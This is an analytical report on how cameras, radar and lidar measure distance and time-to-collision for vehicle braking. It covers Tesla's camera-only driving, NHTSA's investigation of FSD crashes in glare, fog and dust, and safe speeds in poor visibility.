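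A stereo system compares images from two cameras side by side. An object appears at a slightly different position in each image, and this shift is called the disparity. It equals the focal length times the spacing between the cameras, divided by the distance. This is the formula for the width of a car's image, with the camera spacing in place of the car's width. Stereo therefore works on an object of unknown size, but the spacing is usually much smaller than a car's width, so the same pixel error causes a larger distance error. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the disparity at 150 metres is 4 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 37.5 metres.

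If the software measures disparity only in whole pixels, a reading of 4 could mean any distance from 133 to 171 metres. A car travelling at 120 km/h takes more than a second to cross that interval, and the reading stays at 4 throughout. *Safety of Stereo Driver Assistance Systems* (2015) found that the range of possible paths for an object narrows sharply when the disparity changes by one step, so designers have to choose carefully where the steps fall. With poorly chosen settings, a stereo system that never misses a danger also gives many unnecessary warnings. Measuring disparity to a fraction of a pixel reduces the problem. In this example, an error of a tenth of a pixel would put the distance estimate off by 3.75 metres.

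A single camera can use its own motion in a similar way. As the car drives, stationary objects shift and grow in the image, and the car's speed, measured at the wheels, provides the scale. This works only for stationary objects. If the vehicle ahead may be moving, its image could grow in the same way whether it is near and closing slowly or far away and closing quickly.

Neural networks can also learn to estimate depth by training on images paired with distances measured by lidar or another sensor. They can combine many clues, such as the type of vehicle, its position on the road and the objects around it, which helps most when any single clue is unreliable. However, the car at 150 metres is still only 24 pixels wide, and networks need training examples at the distances where they will be used. *TSTTC* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed datasets that pair images with depth and found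 that most of the measurements were at less than 50 metres.

### Time-to-collision without distance

*Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* (Horn, Fang and Masaki, 2007) points out that one camera cannot recover distance or speed without extra information, such as the object's size, but it can recover the ratio of distance to speed, which is the TTC. This is the same principle as tau in human vision, adapted to a camera that takes separate frames.

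Suppose a vehicle's image has one width in an earlier frame and a larger one in a later frame. Image width is inversely proportional to distance, so

new width ÷ old width = old distance ÷ new distance

At a steady closing speed, the difference between the two distances is the closing speed times the time between frames. Substituting this and rearranging gives the TTC at the later frame:

TTC = time between frames × old width ÷ (new width − old width)

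The focal length and the vehicle's real width cancel out of the TTC calculation. Mistaking a 2-metre-wide car for a 1.8-metre-wide one makes the distance estimate 10% too short but does not affect the TTC.

The growth still has to be large enough to measure. When a car travelling at 120 km/h is 150 metres from a stopped car, the stopped car's image grows from 24 pixels to 24.5 in a tenth of a second, and to 27 in half a second. The next table assumes the software mismeasures this growth by half a pixel in either direction.

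| Time between frames | Road used | Growth | True TTC at the end | Estimated TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.5 pixels | 4.4 s | 2.3 to 53 s |
| 0.2 s | 7 m | 1.1 pixels | 4.3 s | 3.0 to 7.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 17 m | 3.0 pixels | 4.0 s | 3.4 to 4.8 s |
| 1 s | 33 m | 6.9 pixels | 3.5 s | 3.3 to 3.8 s |

The estimate is useless after a tenth of a second and good after a full second, but by then the car has travelled 33 metres. On a dry road it can still stop in time, because it needs 96 metres and has 117 left. On a wet road it needs 156 metres, which is more than the 150 it had when the measurement began.

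For a small error, the uncertainty in the TTC is roughly

relative error = pixel error × distance² ÷ (focal length × width × closing speed × time between frames)

The estimate therefore improves quickly as the car gets nearer, as long as the obstacle was visible from far enough away. Miller gives the example of a stopped vehicle just beyond the crest of a hill. Lidar can measure its distance as soon as it appears, while a camera needs longer. Suppose the vehicle appears 110 metres ahead of a car doing 120 km/h on a dry road. If the system needs half a second of camera frames and then another half second to respond, the car hits the vehicle at about 22 km/h. With two lidar scans a tenth of a second apart instead, the car would have enough room to stop.

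This comparison slightly understates what a camera can do, because the system doesn't always need a precise TTC. From 150 metres, the image of a stopped car grows by 3 pixels in half a second, while that of a car travelling at 100 km/h in the same direction, and so approaching at 5.6 metres per second, grows by less than half a pixel. An error of half a pixel would not make one look like the other. Once the software has identified the car ahead as stationary, it can use the automated car's own speed as the closing speed.

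### Dickmanns and the sudden cut-in

Ernst Dickmanns' camera-guided sedans, which reached 130 km/h in the 1990s, had very little computing power. According to Miller, each had two wide-angle cameras for the area nearby and two telephoto cameras for distant detail. To save computing time, the software mainly processed the most important parts of the image. Changes in lighting could disrupt it, and because the images were black and white, it could not distinguish yellow lines at roadworks from the white ones they were painted over.

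The software failed on sudden cut-ins because it had no earlier measurements of the new vehicle to refine, and the gap was already short. At 25 frames a second, collecting five frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 7 metres. A vehicle changing lanes also turns slightly, which changes the width of its image even if the distance stays the same.

Hofmann, Rieder and Dickmanns (2000), in *EMS-Vision*, combined cameras with radar on a Mercedes 500 SEL. The radar measured distances from 2 to 130 metres to within 1.5 metres. It also measured closing speed, which they considered difficult to get precisely from vision because a flat image loses distance information. The radar detected possible vehicles, and the software checked each one in the camera images and worked out which lane it was in. If weather or lighting made the cameras unusable, the car switched to radar-only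 cruise control.

The result was a cruise control rather than an emergency system. It could brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², and the radar software ignored vehicles below a certain speed, so it would not have reacted to a stopped car.

### Measured errors in camera-based TTC

In 2011, *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System* noted that no production vehicle used cameras as its only sensor for forward collision alerts. The system it describes estimated TTC from the change in image scale, and tests on a track and on public roads indicated that it would pass the US government's confirmation test for such alerts.

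Most systems of this kind have to recognise a vehicle before they can measure its growth in the image. *Direct Vehicle Collision Detection from Motion in Driving Video* (Kilicarslan and Zheng, 2017) describes a method that tries to avoid this step. The software averages a strip of pixels along the horizon into a single line for each frame, then stacks the lines to show how edges move over time. An object on a collision course stays in nearly the same direction, so its edges hardly move sideways. The software looks for such edges and checks whether the image there is also growing vertically. In principle, this can detect an obstacle that a recognition system has never learned to identify. But shadows and road markings can also make parts of the image grow, so the software has to rule them out.

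Shi and colleagues provide better evidence of how accurate TTC estimates are. They recorded traffic from heavy trucks on highways and city streets and selected more than 200,000 sequences, each showing one vehicle in six frames over half a second. The true TTC came from lidar, supplemented by radar, and the test was to estimate it from a single camera's images.

Comparing the sizes of the boxes that a detection program drew around the vehicle gave an average error of 54%. A box can be accurate enough to locate a vehicle even when the error in its edges is larger than the vehicle's growth between images. Shi and colleagues therefore compared the images inside the boxes, resizing one by many different amounts to find the best match with the other. Comparing raw pixels reduced the average error to 29%, and comparing features extracted by a neural network reduced it to 12.3%.

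| True TTC | Average error, boxes | Average error, raw pixels | Average error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 s | 58% | 11% | 6.5% |
| 3 to 6 s | 56% | 14% | 8.8% |
| 6 to 20 s | 55% | 29% | 13.1% |

At a TTC of 3 seconds, an error of 6.5% is about 0.2 seconds. At 4.5 seconds, an error of 8.8% is 0.4 seconds. The second error means the neural network misjudged how much the vehicle's image grew over half a second by about 1% of the image's width. For a car 24 pixels wide, that would be a quarter of a pixel, which is half the error assumed in the table of frame times.

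The error also shrank when the neural network compared frames further apart in time. On a separate set of recordings, its average TTC error was 29.5% for frames 0.1 seconds apart, 15.9% at 0.3 seconds and 12.1% at 0.5 seconds. If the pixel error had stayed the same, the TTC error would have fallen by a factor of five from the shortest interval to the longest. It fell by a factor of only 2.4, perhaps because a vehicle's appearance changes more over a longer interval, which makes the images harder to match.

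A camera would probably do worse than these figures on a fast motorway. The truck's average speed in the training data was 19 metres per second, or 69 km/h. At that speed, even a stationary vehicle with a TTC of 4.5 seconds is only 86 metres away. At 120 km/h it would be 150 metres away, and its image would be much smaller. Shi and colleagues also left out vehicles whose boxes were smaller than 15 by 15 pixels. With the narrowest of their cameras, a car 1.8 metres wide would shrink to 15 pixels at roughly 185 metres, so they would probably have excluded the stopped car 200 metres ahead in the opening example. The software was also given the boxes in the test, so the results do not show how often it would have failed to find the vehicle. Badly placed boxes and vehicles that were mostly hidden still caused large errors.

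*oTTC* (Khan, Rizvi and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to estimate each object's TTC from a single image. One image cannot show an object growing, but the paper suggests that motion blur contains some of the same information. It compares this network with one that predicts distance and speed separately, from which TTC is then calculated. Predicting TTC directly gave a slightly lower error overall (376 against 391, on a scale that measures errors in the change of distance between frames). The error was lower for cars, trucks and motorcycles, but higher for buses and much higher for pedestrians (291 against 184). These results modestly support the idea that software should estimate TTC directly.

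A single image is a poor basis for emergency braking at long range. On another dataset, with frames a tenth of a second apart, the network's average error for approaching objects was equivalent to about 1% of the distance. At a TTC of 4.5 seconds, the distance shrinks by only 2.2% in a tenth of a second, so an error of that size would change the estimate to 3.1 or 8.2 seconds. Blur is also unlikely to help much with a distant car, because at 150 metres and 120 km/h the image of the stopped car grows by only about 0.05 pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second.

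### Radar and lidar

Sterling Anderson, who ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in 2015 and 2016, argued for radar in an October 2026 interview, saying that cameras cannot measure instantaneous speed as radar does. IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026) summarises the interview in Chinese. Anderson is now chief product officer at General Motors, which plans to use cameras, radar and lidar together, so he is also defending his employer's design. His technical point is still correct, because a camera needs at least two frames to measure how much an object's image has grown, and frames close together give a poor estimate.

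The precision of a radar's closing speed depends on how long it listens to the echo:

smallest speed difference = wavelength ÷ (2 × listening time)

A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so by measuring the echo for 20 milliseconds it can distinguish speeds about 0.1 metres per second apart. This resolution does not depend on distance, provided the echo is strong enough.

Lidar typically measures distance to within a few centimetres. If each measurement is accurate to within 3 centimetres, two scans a tenth of a second apart give the closing speed to within 0.6 metres per second.

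The table compares the sensors for the stopped car at 150 metres. The camera figures assume a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a half-pixel error, and the closing-speed error also assumes a known distance. The angular resolution of radar and lidar comes from Schoettle, and the radar's distance error comes from Hofmann and colleagues.

| Sensor | Distance error | Closing-speed error | Time needed for closing speed | Width of the smallest detail |
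|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single camera | 3 m, or about 15 m if the assumed width is 10% wrong | 5.6 m/s | 0.5 s | 7.5 cm |
| Radar | 1.5 m (a radar from 2000, up to 130 m) | 0.1 m/s | 0.02 s | 1.3 to 13 m |
| Lidar | 3 cm | 0.6 m/s | 0.1 s | 26 cm |

A camera estimates closing speed about ten times less accurately than lidar and more than fifty times less accurately than radar, and it takes longer. It is the best of the three sensors for direction and detail.

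Radar's precision is useful only if the software can match each echo to the right object. Stopped cars are difficult to separate from signs and bridges. Hofmann and colleagues found that reflections from crash barriers could cause false alarms, and that two vehicles side by side at similar speeds could appear as one. A motorcycle beside a truck could disappear from the radar's output. Radars with finer angular resolution reduce these problems. In 2021, when Tesla was removing radar from its cars, Elon Musk said that high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone but that no such radar existed. Several are now on sale, according to IT之家.

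Lidar's range depends on how much light the target reflects. The echo from a surface larger than the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so a lidar that can just detect a pale surface at 200 metres would detect one that reflects a tenth as much light only within about 63 metres, which is too close for a car at 120 km/h to stop. The back of a black car is usually easier to detect than this suggests, because number plates and rear reflectors return much more light than black paint, but a dark tyre lying in the road has no reflectors.

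### Whether Tesla's cameras are short-sighted

John Krafcik, the former chief executive of Waymo, argues that Tesla's cameras are also worse than human eyes. In an interview quoted in Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026), he describes a car with seven 5-megapixel cameras, only one with a narrow view. He says that spreading the pixels over wide views makes the effective vision "more like 20/60 or 20/70", and that most of the cameras "wouldn't even pass a DMV vision test".

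A person with 20/60 vision has to be 20 feet from something to see detail that a person with normal vision can see from 60 feet. Normal (20/20) vision can resolve details one-sixtieth of a degree across, close to the 0.02 degrees that Schoettle gives for the eye. Krafcik's figures therefore correspond to details of 0.05 to 0.06 degrees.

Blogordie, a personal blog, reports that front-camera recordings from Tesla's Hardware 4, introduced in 2023, are 2,896 pixels wide and 1,876 high. That is 5.4 megapixels, in line with Krafcik's description. The camera's sharpness depends on the angle those pixels cover. The next table gives three examples, assuming the pixels are spread evenly. The better acuity in each range is based on one pixel per detail, and the worse on two, which is more realistic for reading letters.

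| Horizontal view | Angle per pixel | Equivalent acuity | Width of a car at 150 m | Distance error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 0.012° | 20/15 to 20/29 | 57 pixels | 2.6 m |
| 50° | 0.017° | 20/21 to 20/41 | 40 pixels | 3.8 m |
| 120° | 0.041° | 20/50 to 20/100 | 17 pixels | 9.0 m |

Krafcik's estimate is reasonable for a wide-angle camera but too pessimistic for a narrow-angle one with the same number of pixels, which comes close to or matches normal eyesight. A narrow-angle camera matters most for seeing a stopped car far ahead, while wide-angle cameras mainly cover areas where other vehicles are closer.

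His remark about the vision test is also roughly right for the wide cameras. To pass the California DMV's screening, a driver needs 20/40 vision when using both eyes. The stronger eye must also reach 20/40 on its own, and the weaker one can be no worse than 20/70. However, drivers who fail the screening go to a vision specialist and may still be allowed to take a driving test, unless their vision is 20/200 or worse.

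The one direct test comes from a committed opponent of Tesla's software. Dan O'Dowd, founder of the campaign group The Dawn Project, told an interviewer that his team had tested a 2023 Model 3's cameras with an eye chart at night. The cameras could resolve the 20/60 letters but not the 20/40 ones, according to JBizNews. That car had older one-megapixel cameras, so the result is weak evidence about the newer ones.

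A camera that resolves less detail than a healthy eye can still detect an approach earlier than a driver does, because drivers are poor at noticing slow growth in a car's image even when they can see the car clearly. The lowest common estimate of the human threshold is 0.003 radians per second, which a driver doing 120 km/h reaches 141 metres from a stopped car. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, that is a growth of 6 pixels per second. If the software can measure growth to within half a pixel over half a second, its error is 1 pixel per second. Even if it waited until the growth was three times its error, it would detect the approach from 200 metres away.

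### How far better cameras and software reduce the error

Telephoto lenses and extra pixels both increase the focal length in pixels. Doubling this focal length halves the error at a given distance, but it extends the range at which a camera achieves a given accuracy by only 41%, because the error grows with the square of distance. Doubling that range takes four times the focal length, which requires either a view about a quarter as wide or four times as many pixels across the image.

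Tesla has said that its telephoto camera could see up to 250 metres ahead and its main camera 150 metres, according to Not a Tesla App, a website for Tesla owners. These figures are for a set of three front cameras, which Hardware 4 reduced to two. They also describe how far away a camera can see a vehicle, not how far away software can measure its closing speed. To a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 250 metres away appears 14 pixels wide, and at a closing speed of 120 km/h it widens by about 1 pixel in half a second.

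Using more frames also helps. According to Blogordie, Hardware 4 records 24 frames a second, so half a second contains 13 frames, counting both ends. Fitting a line through all 13 widths, instead of comparing only the first and last, reduces the error in the growth rate by about 37% if the errors in different frames are independent. Often they are not, because a shadow that makes the software misplace the edge of a car in one frame will probably do so in the next.

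A trained neural network can estimate distance more reliably by identifying the type of vehicle. It can also use hazard lights, a warning triangle or people standing beside a car to recognise that the car is stationary before its growth in the image is easy to measure. How much time this saves depends on which clues are visible in the scene.

The table shows how much these improvements help at the point where a car travelling at 120 km/h has to start responding to a stopped vehicle. It assumes half a second between frames and a half-pixel error in the measured growth. Halving the pixel error would have the same effect as doubling the focal length.

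| Road | Distance | True TTC | Estimate, focal length 2,000 pixels | Estimate, focal length 4,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 96 m | 2.9 s | 2.6 to 3.2 s | 2.8 to 3.0 s |
| Wet | 156 m | 4.7 s | 3.8 to 6.0 s | 4.2 to 5.3 s |

On a dry road, even a camera with the shorter focal length is accurate enough if the system brakes about 0.3 seconds earlier than necessary. On a wet road, the system would have to brake about 1.3 seconds early with the same camera. It would then be braking about 200 metres away, where its estimate is even less certain. The longer focal length reduces this allowance to 0.6 seconds, or 20 metres. In clear conditions, good cameras can therefore measure an approach well enough for a car to stop from 120 km/h on a dry road, but with little margin on a wet one.

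## Camera-only driving on the road: crashes in poor visibility and the case for cameras

In fog, in dust or facing a low sun, even a high-resolution camera may not detect a stopped car until it is very close. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from Teslas, because the company sells large numbers of cars that drive with cameras alone. Tesla stopped fitting front radar in May 2021 and dropped ultrasonic sensors the following year, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*.

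### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla made its best-known argument for cameras at an investor event in April 2019. Its cars still had radar then, and Tesla was arguing against lidar, which Elon Musk called "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision, pointed out that the audience had driven there using their eyes, not lasers. Roads are also designed for sight. Lane markings, signs, traffic lights and brake lights all convey information through shape and colour, so a self-driving car needs very good vision whatever other sensors it has. Tesla argued that if the car's vision is good enough, the other sensors add expense but little benefit.

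Human drivers show that sight can be enough to drive about as well as people do. But people also crash in fog, and even in clear daylight a driver doing 120 km/h has barely enough time to stop for a stationary car. A company that promises to be much safer than people therefore needs more evidence than the human example. Drivers also usually know when they can't see, and they slow down, lower the sun visor or pull over. A camera system has to do something equivalent.

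Tesla's argument about data is stronger. Cheap sensors can go into every car, and a large fleet records rare events that a small one would miss. By March 2025, Tesla's customers had driven 3.6 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to EVXL's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025). Something that happens once in 10 million miles would have happened about 360 times. More examples help software recognise an overturned truck or a mattress in the road, but only if light from the object reaches the camera.

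Musk defended removing radar by arguing that a second sensor can make a car less safe. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote in messages that Electrek published. The car's software needs a rule for when the camera and the radar disagree, and a crude rule can make the car less safe even though a second measurement should add information.

Suppose that in clear weather a camera misses 1 obstacle in 100 and misidentifies 1 overhead sign in 100,000 as an obstacle. An old, coarse radar also misses 1 obstacle in 100, but it misidentifies 1 overhead sign in 100 as an obstacle. In strong glare the camera misses half of all obstacles, while the radar is unaffected. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent.

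| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed, clear weather | Obstacles missed, glare | False alarms at signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 100 |
| Brake only if both do | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 million |

A car that braked for one sign in 100 would be dangerous on a motorway, and a car that braked only when both sensors detected an obstacle would miss more obstacles than one with a camera alone. Musk's argument is reasonable for a radar like this if these are the only rules available. However, software can adjust the weight of each sensor to suit the conditions, relying more on the radar when the camera is dazzled. A radar with finer resolution, which Musk agreed would help, would also mistake fewer signs for obstacles.

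In April 2025, Tesla told investors that it had developed "direct photon-counting" to deal with glare. A camera's sensor measures how much light falls on each pixel. Normally a processor turns those measurements into a picture that looks good to people, which may leave the whole area around the sun white. A neural network that receives the original measurements could still find a faint outline there.

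This should help, but Tesla's claim that the method eliminates the problem is hard to believe. Once a pixel has collected all the light it can hold, the detail is lost. Glare also hides weak differences before that point, because light arrives as separate photons and their count varies at random by about its square root. Suppose a car's image differs from the road behind it by 100 photons per pixel. Against a background of 1,000 photons, the random variation is about 32, so the car stands out. If sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen raises the background to 100,000, the variation is about 316 and a single pixel no longer shows the car. Software can recover it by averaging 100 pixels, but this loses fine detail, and a distant car covers few pixels.

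Tesla presented the system to NHTSA, the US regulator, in July 2025. It asked the agency to keep the presentation secret, including data from low-visibility situations, arguing that publication would help competitors (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't check how much of an improvement the method is.

### The Williston crash

Both sides of this argument sometimes cite a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 miles an hour (119 km/h), and the car's driver died. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

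The car had a radar as well as a camera, so the crash was not simply a failure of vision. A coarse radar has as much difficulty telling a trailer crossing at right angles from an overhead sign as it does a stopped car. Soon after the crash, Musk said the radar software screened out objects that looked like overhead signs to avoid braking for signs. In September 2016, Tesla moved away from the last rule in the table when it announced software that could brake on radar evidence without camera confirmation. It began removing the radar less than five years later.

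The Williston crash therefore provides little evidence about cameras alone, but it does show that a second sensor is useful only if the software acts on it. The car's emergency braking was also not designed for vehicles crossing its path, which was one reason NHTSA closed its investigation in 2017 without finding a defect. The agency estimated that the driver could have seen the trailer for at least 7 seconds. At that speed, the car would travel about 230 metres in 7 seconds, and an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop on a dry road in about 130 metres.

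### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The evidence on cameras without radar comes mainly from an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's FSD (PE24031). NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after carmakers' mandatory reports included four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into an area of poor visibility. The causes included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

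By March 2026 the count had reached nine, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. Its closing summary of the earlier stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect that common road conditions were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

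NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions. They happened in similar surroundings, and the system again missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each crash, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The summary omits speeds, distances and whether those vehicles were moving. Whether they were moving matters for the argument about radar, because even an old radar follows a moving vehicle well through fog but might have ignored a stopped one.

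Tesla has had software to detect impaired cameras since it began removing radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed.

NHTSA's investigation has narrowed. In 2024, the agency described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It now describes it as a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. This is a more limited criticism than saying that cameras are inadequate, because a camera-only car could address it by noticing fog at once and either slowing down or handing over to an attentive driver in good time. But NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the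 summary that opened the new stage of the investigation, raises doubts about the updated software as well as the original. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla should be able to identify these crashes, since its best argument for cameras is how much it learns from its fleet.

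### How fast a car can go in fog

Poor visibility is dangerous because the car first detects a hazard at a shorter distance, which leaves a shorter TTC. A car doing 120 km/h that first detects a stopped vehicle at 60 metres has a TTC of 1.8 seconds. If it starts braking half a second later, at 7 m/s², it hits the vehicle at 81 km/h. If it brakes at 4 m/s² instead, on a wet road, it hits at about 100 km/h.

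Solving the stopping formula for speed gives the fastest approach that still allows a stop:

highest speed = deceleration × (√(delay² + 2 × distance ÷ deceleration) − delay)

For a distance of 60 metres, a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the square root is 5.5 seconds. Subtracting the delay leaves 5 seconds, and multiplying by the deceleration gives 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, as the highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance. On a dry road, the highest speed is 92 km/h.

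The safe speed is lower if the driver has to brake instead of the system. The last two columns of the table are for a driver who sees the stopped vehicle at the same distance and takes 1.5 seconds to react.

| Stopped vehicle first detected at | System brakes, dry | System brakes, wet | Driver brakes, dry | Driver brakes, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 49 km/h | 45 km/h | 38 km/h |
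| 60 m | 92 km/h | 72 km/h | 73 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 95 km/h | 102 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 150 m | 153 km/h | 118 km/h | 131 km/h | 105 km/h |

These speeds leave no margin and assume the system detects immediately that the vehicle has stopped. If the cameras take another half-second to do so, the safe speeds at 60 metres fall to 82 km/h on a dry road and 66 km/h on a wet one.

Strictly, the formula limits the closing speed. Many drivers follow traffic through fog at 100 km/h, and this causes no trouble as long as everyone keeps moving. But if a car stops, the one behind it is suddenly closing at its full road speed, and the gap is already short.

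Better cameras help less in fog than in clear air. Fog scatters light, so the contrast between an object and its background shrinks by the same proportion with every extra metre. Meteorologists put the limit of visibility roughly where 5% of the contrast remains. A camera that could work with 1% would be five times as sensitive, but when visibility is 60 metres it would detect a dark, unlit object at only 92 metres. Another fivefold improvement would add only 32 metres. The first improvement would still be worthwhile, because it would raise the safe speed on a dry road from 92 to 117 km/h. The published evidence doesn't show that Tesla's photon-counting achieves anything like it.

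Glare can begin within a second when the road bends towards the sun or the car leaves a tunnel. A car can approach a bend at a speed suited to 200 metres of visibility and come out of it with only 40 metres.

A TTC alarm cannot solve this problem. The software can't calculate a TTC for a vehicle it has not detected, and once the vehicle appears it may be too late. At 120 km/h, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs a TTC of 3.9 seconds to stop on a dry road, more than twice the 1.8 seconds available at 60 metres. The warning has to come when visibility drops, before a hazard appears. NHTSA's complaint about late alerts matters more than it might seem, because an alert that arrives with the hazard leaves the driver very little time to react.

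### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several cover the quantities in the calculation above. The agency asked for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect an object and classify one, and how accurately it measures closing speed, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to detect that its view is impaired, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and to disengage.

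If the system took one second to recognise fog and another half-second to issue the alert, and the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, a car at 100 km/h would travel 83 metres before it began to slow. It would need another 55 metres to stop.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. Softening a warning can be justified, since drivers learn to ignore one that sounds too often, and NHTSA has asked what studies Tesla based the change on. It has also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether these caused the system to miss more real problems.

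The regulator is also interested in what drivers expect, so it lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. One, from Tesla's account on X, is that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have no reason to take over in fog.

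The request that attracted the most attention was for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had given the document to NHTSA earlier in the investigation, and the agency says it appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system and to changes in the software that detects impaired cameras. So Tesla probably did discuss those limits internally, but its conclusions are not public. Electrek, which is often critical of the company, thinks the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title.

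Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The company asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes, and NHTSA agreed to 23 September (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The answers about detection distances and the softened alert were still due in August. By early December there was no sign of a public version of the answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

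A full public answer is unlikely. Tesla asked for its first response in the investigation, which included its own analysis of how effective FSD is, to stay confidential "in perpetuity". It argued that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024)). Its reply to another set of questions in the summer of 2025 was entirely confidential, so NHTSA had no public version to release (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025)). Companies often protect technical details, and Tesla may have trade secrets to guard. But Tesla has the detection distances in fog that would settle much of the argument about its cameras.

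### What nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can show

The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Dividing the nine crashes by that number doesn't give a useful crash rate, because some owners use FSD every day and some hardly ever, and most driving takes place in good visibility.

Mileage in poor visibility would be a better basis, but nobody outside Tesla knows it. Nine crashes in the 3.6 billion miles driven by March 2025 would be one per 400 million miles. If 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, the rate in such conditions would be one per 4 million miles, and if 0.1% were, it would be one per 400,000. These figures are only illustrations, because the crashes and the miles cover different periods, the count may be incomplete, and supervising drivers prevented an unknown number of other crashes.

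A rate would also need a comparison, most obviously with people driving similar cars without FSD in the same conditions, and with Teslas that still had a working radar. NHTSA has asked for the mileage in each driving mode for each month since July 2024, which would help with the first comparison if Tesla could also separate out the miles in poor visibility. It won't help with the second, because Tesla had begun removing radar three years earlier. The request for any tests in poor visibility that Tesla ran before and after removing radar is more promising for that comparison.

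NHTSA selected these crashes because they involved glare, fog or dust, which explains the pattern Electrek emphasizes. They can't be used to estimate what share of all FSD crashes happen in poor visibility.

Even without a mileage figure, the nine crashes are good evidence of a particular fault. FSD repeatedly failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or detected it too late to help the driver, and Tesla does not expect that its update would have changed most of the outcomes. It is still unknown whether FSD in fog is more dangerous than a person driving in fog, or than the same car with radar.

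Larger crash counts have the same weakness. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) reported 236 crashes with Tesla driver assistance in use in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four were fatal. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more fatal crashes in November and complained that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. These totals mix Autopilot with FSD and include crashes in all kinds of weather. The record may also partly reflect more driving, since the total distance driven with FSD grew by about a quarter in the first three months of 2025 alone.

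### Tesla's cars without drivers

Everything so far concerns cars with a driver who is supposed to take over. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so if fog cuts the view to 60 metres, the car itself has to detect the poor visibility and slow to the speeds in the table, or stop somewhere safe.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee supervising from the passenger seat. When the service added highway trips in September 2025, Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat for those trips, evidently because it thought highway speeds called for more caution. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so an employee can't take that role in it. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. It estimated there were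 about 1,000 Cybercabs, of which Tesla had put only a small number into service (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). The audit summary does not mention whether the Cybercabs in service use highways.

NHTSA has also asked how the robotaxis cope with poor weather. Tesla replied in 2025 and marked every answer as confidential, InsideEVs reported.

There is little public information about the service's safety. Tesla reported several crashes from Austin in 2025, while employees were still supervising the cars. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that the robotaxis break speed limits in school zones. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four incidents and no crashes. But the petition is about speeding, so we can't infer from it how often the cars crash.

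Even a complete list of crashes would not establish whether the cars are safe at highway speed. Analysts have to separate trips with an employee on board from trips without one, and a low crash rate on city streets does not show whether a car can stop from 120 km/h. A fair comparison with Waymo, which also carries passengers on freeways, would need driverless miles on similar roads in similar weather.

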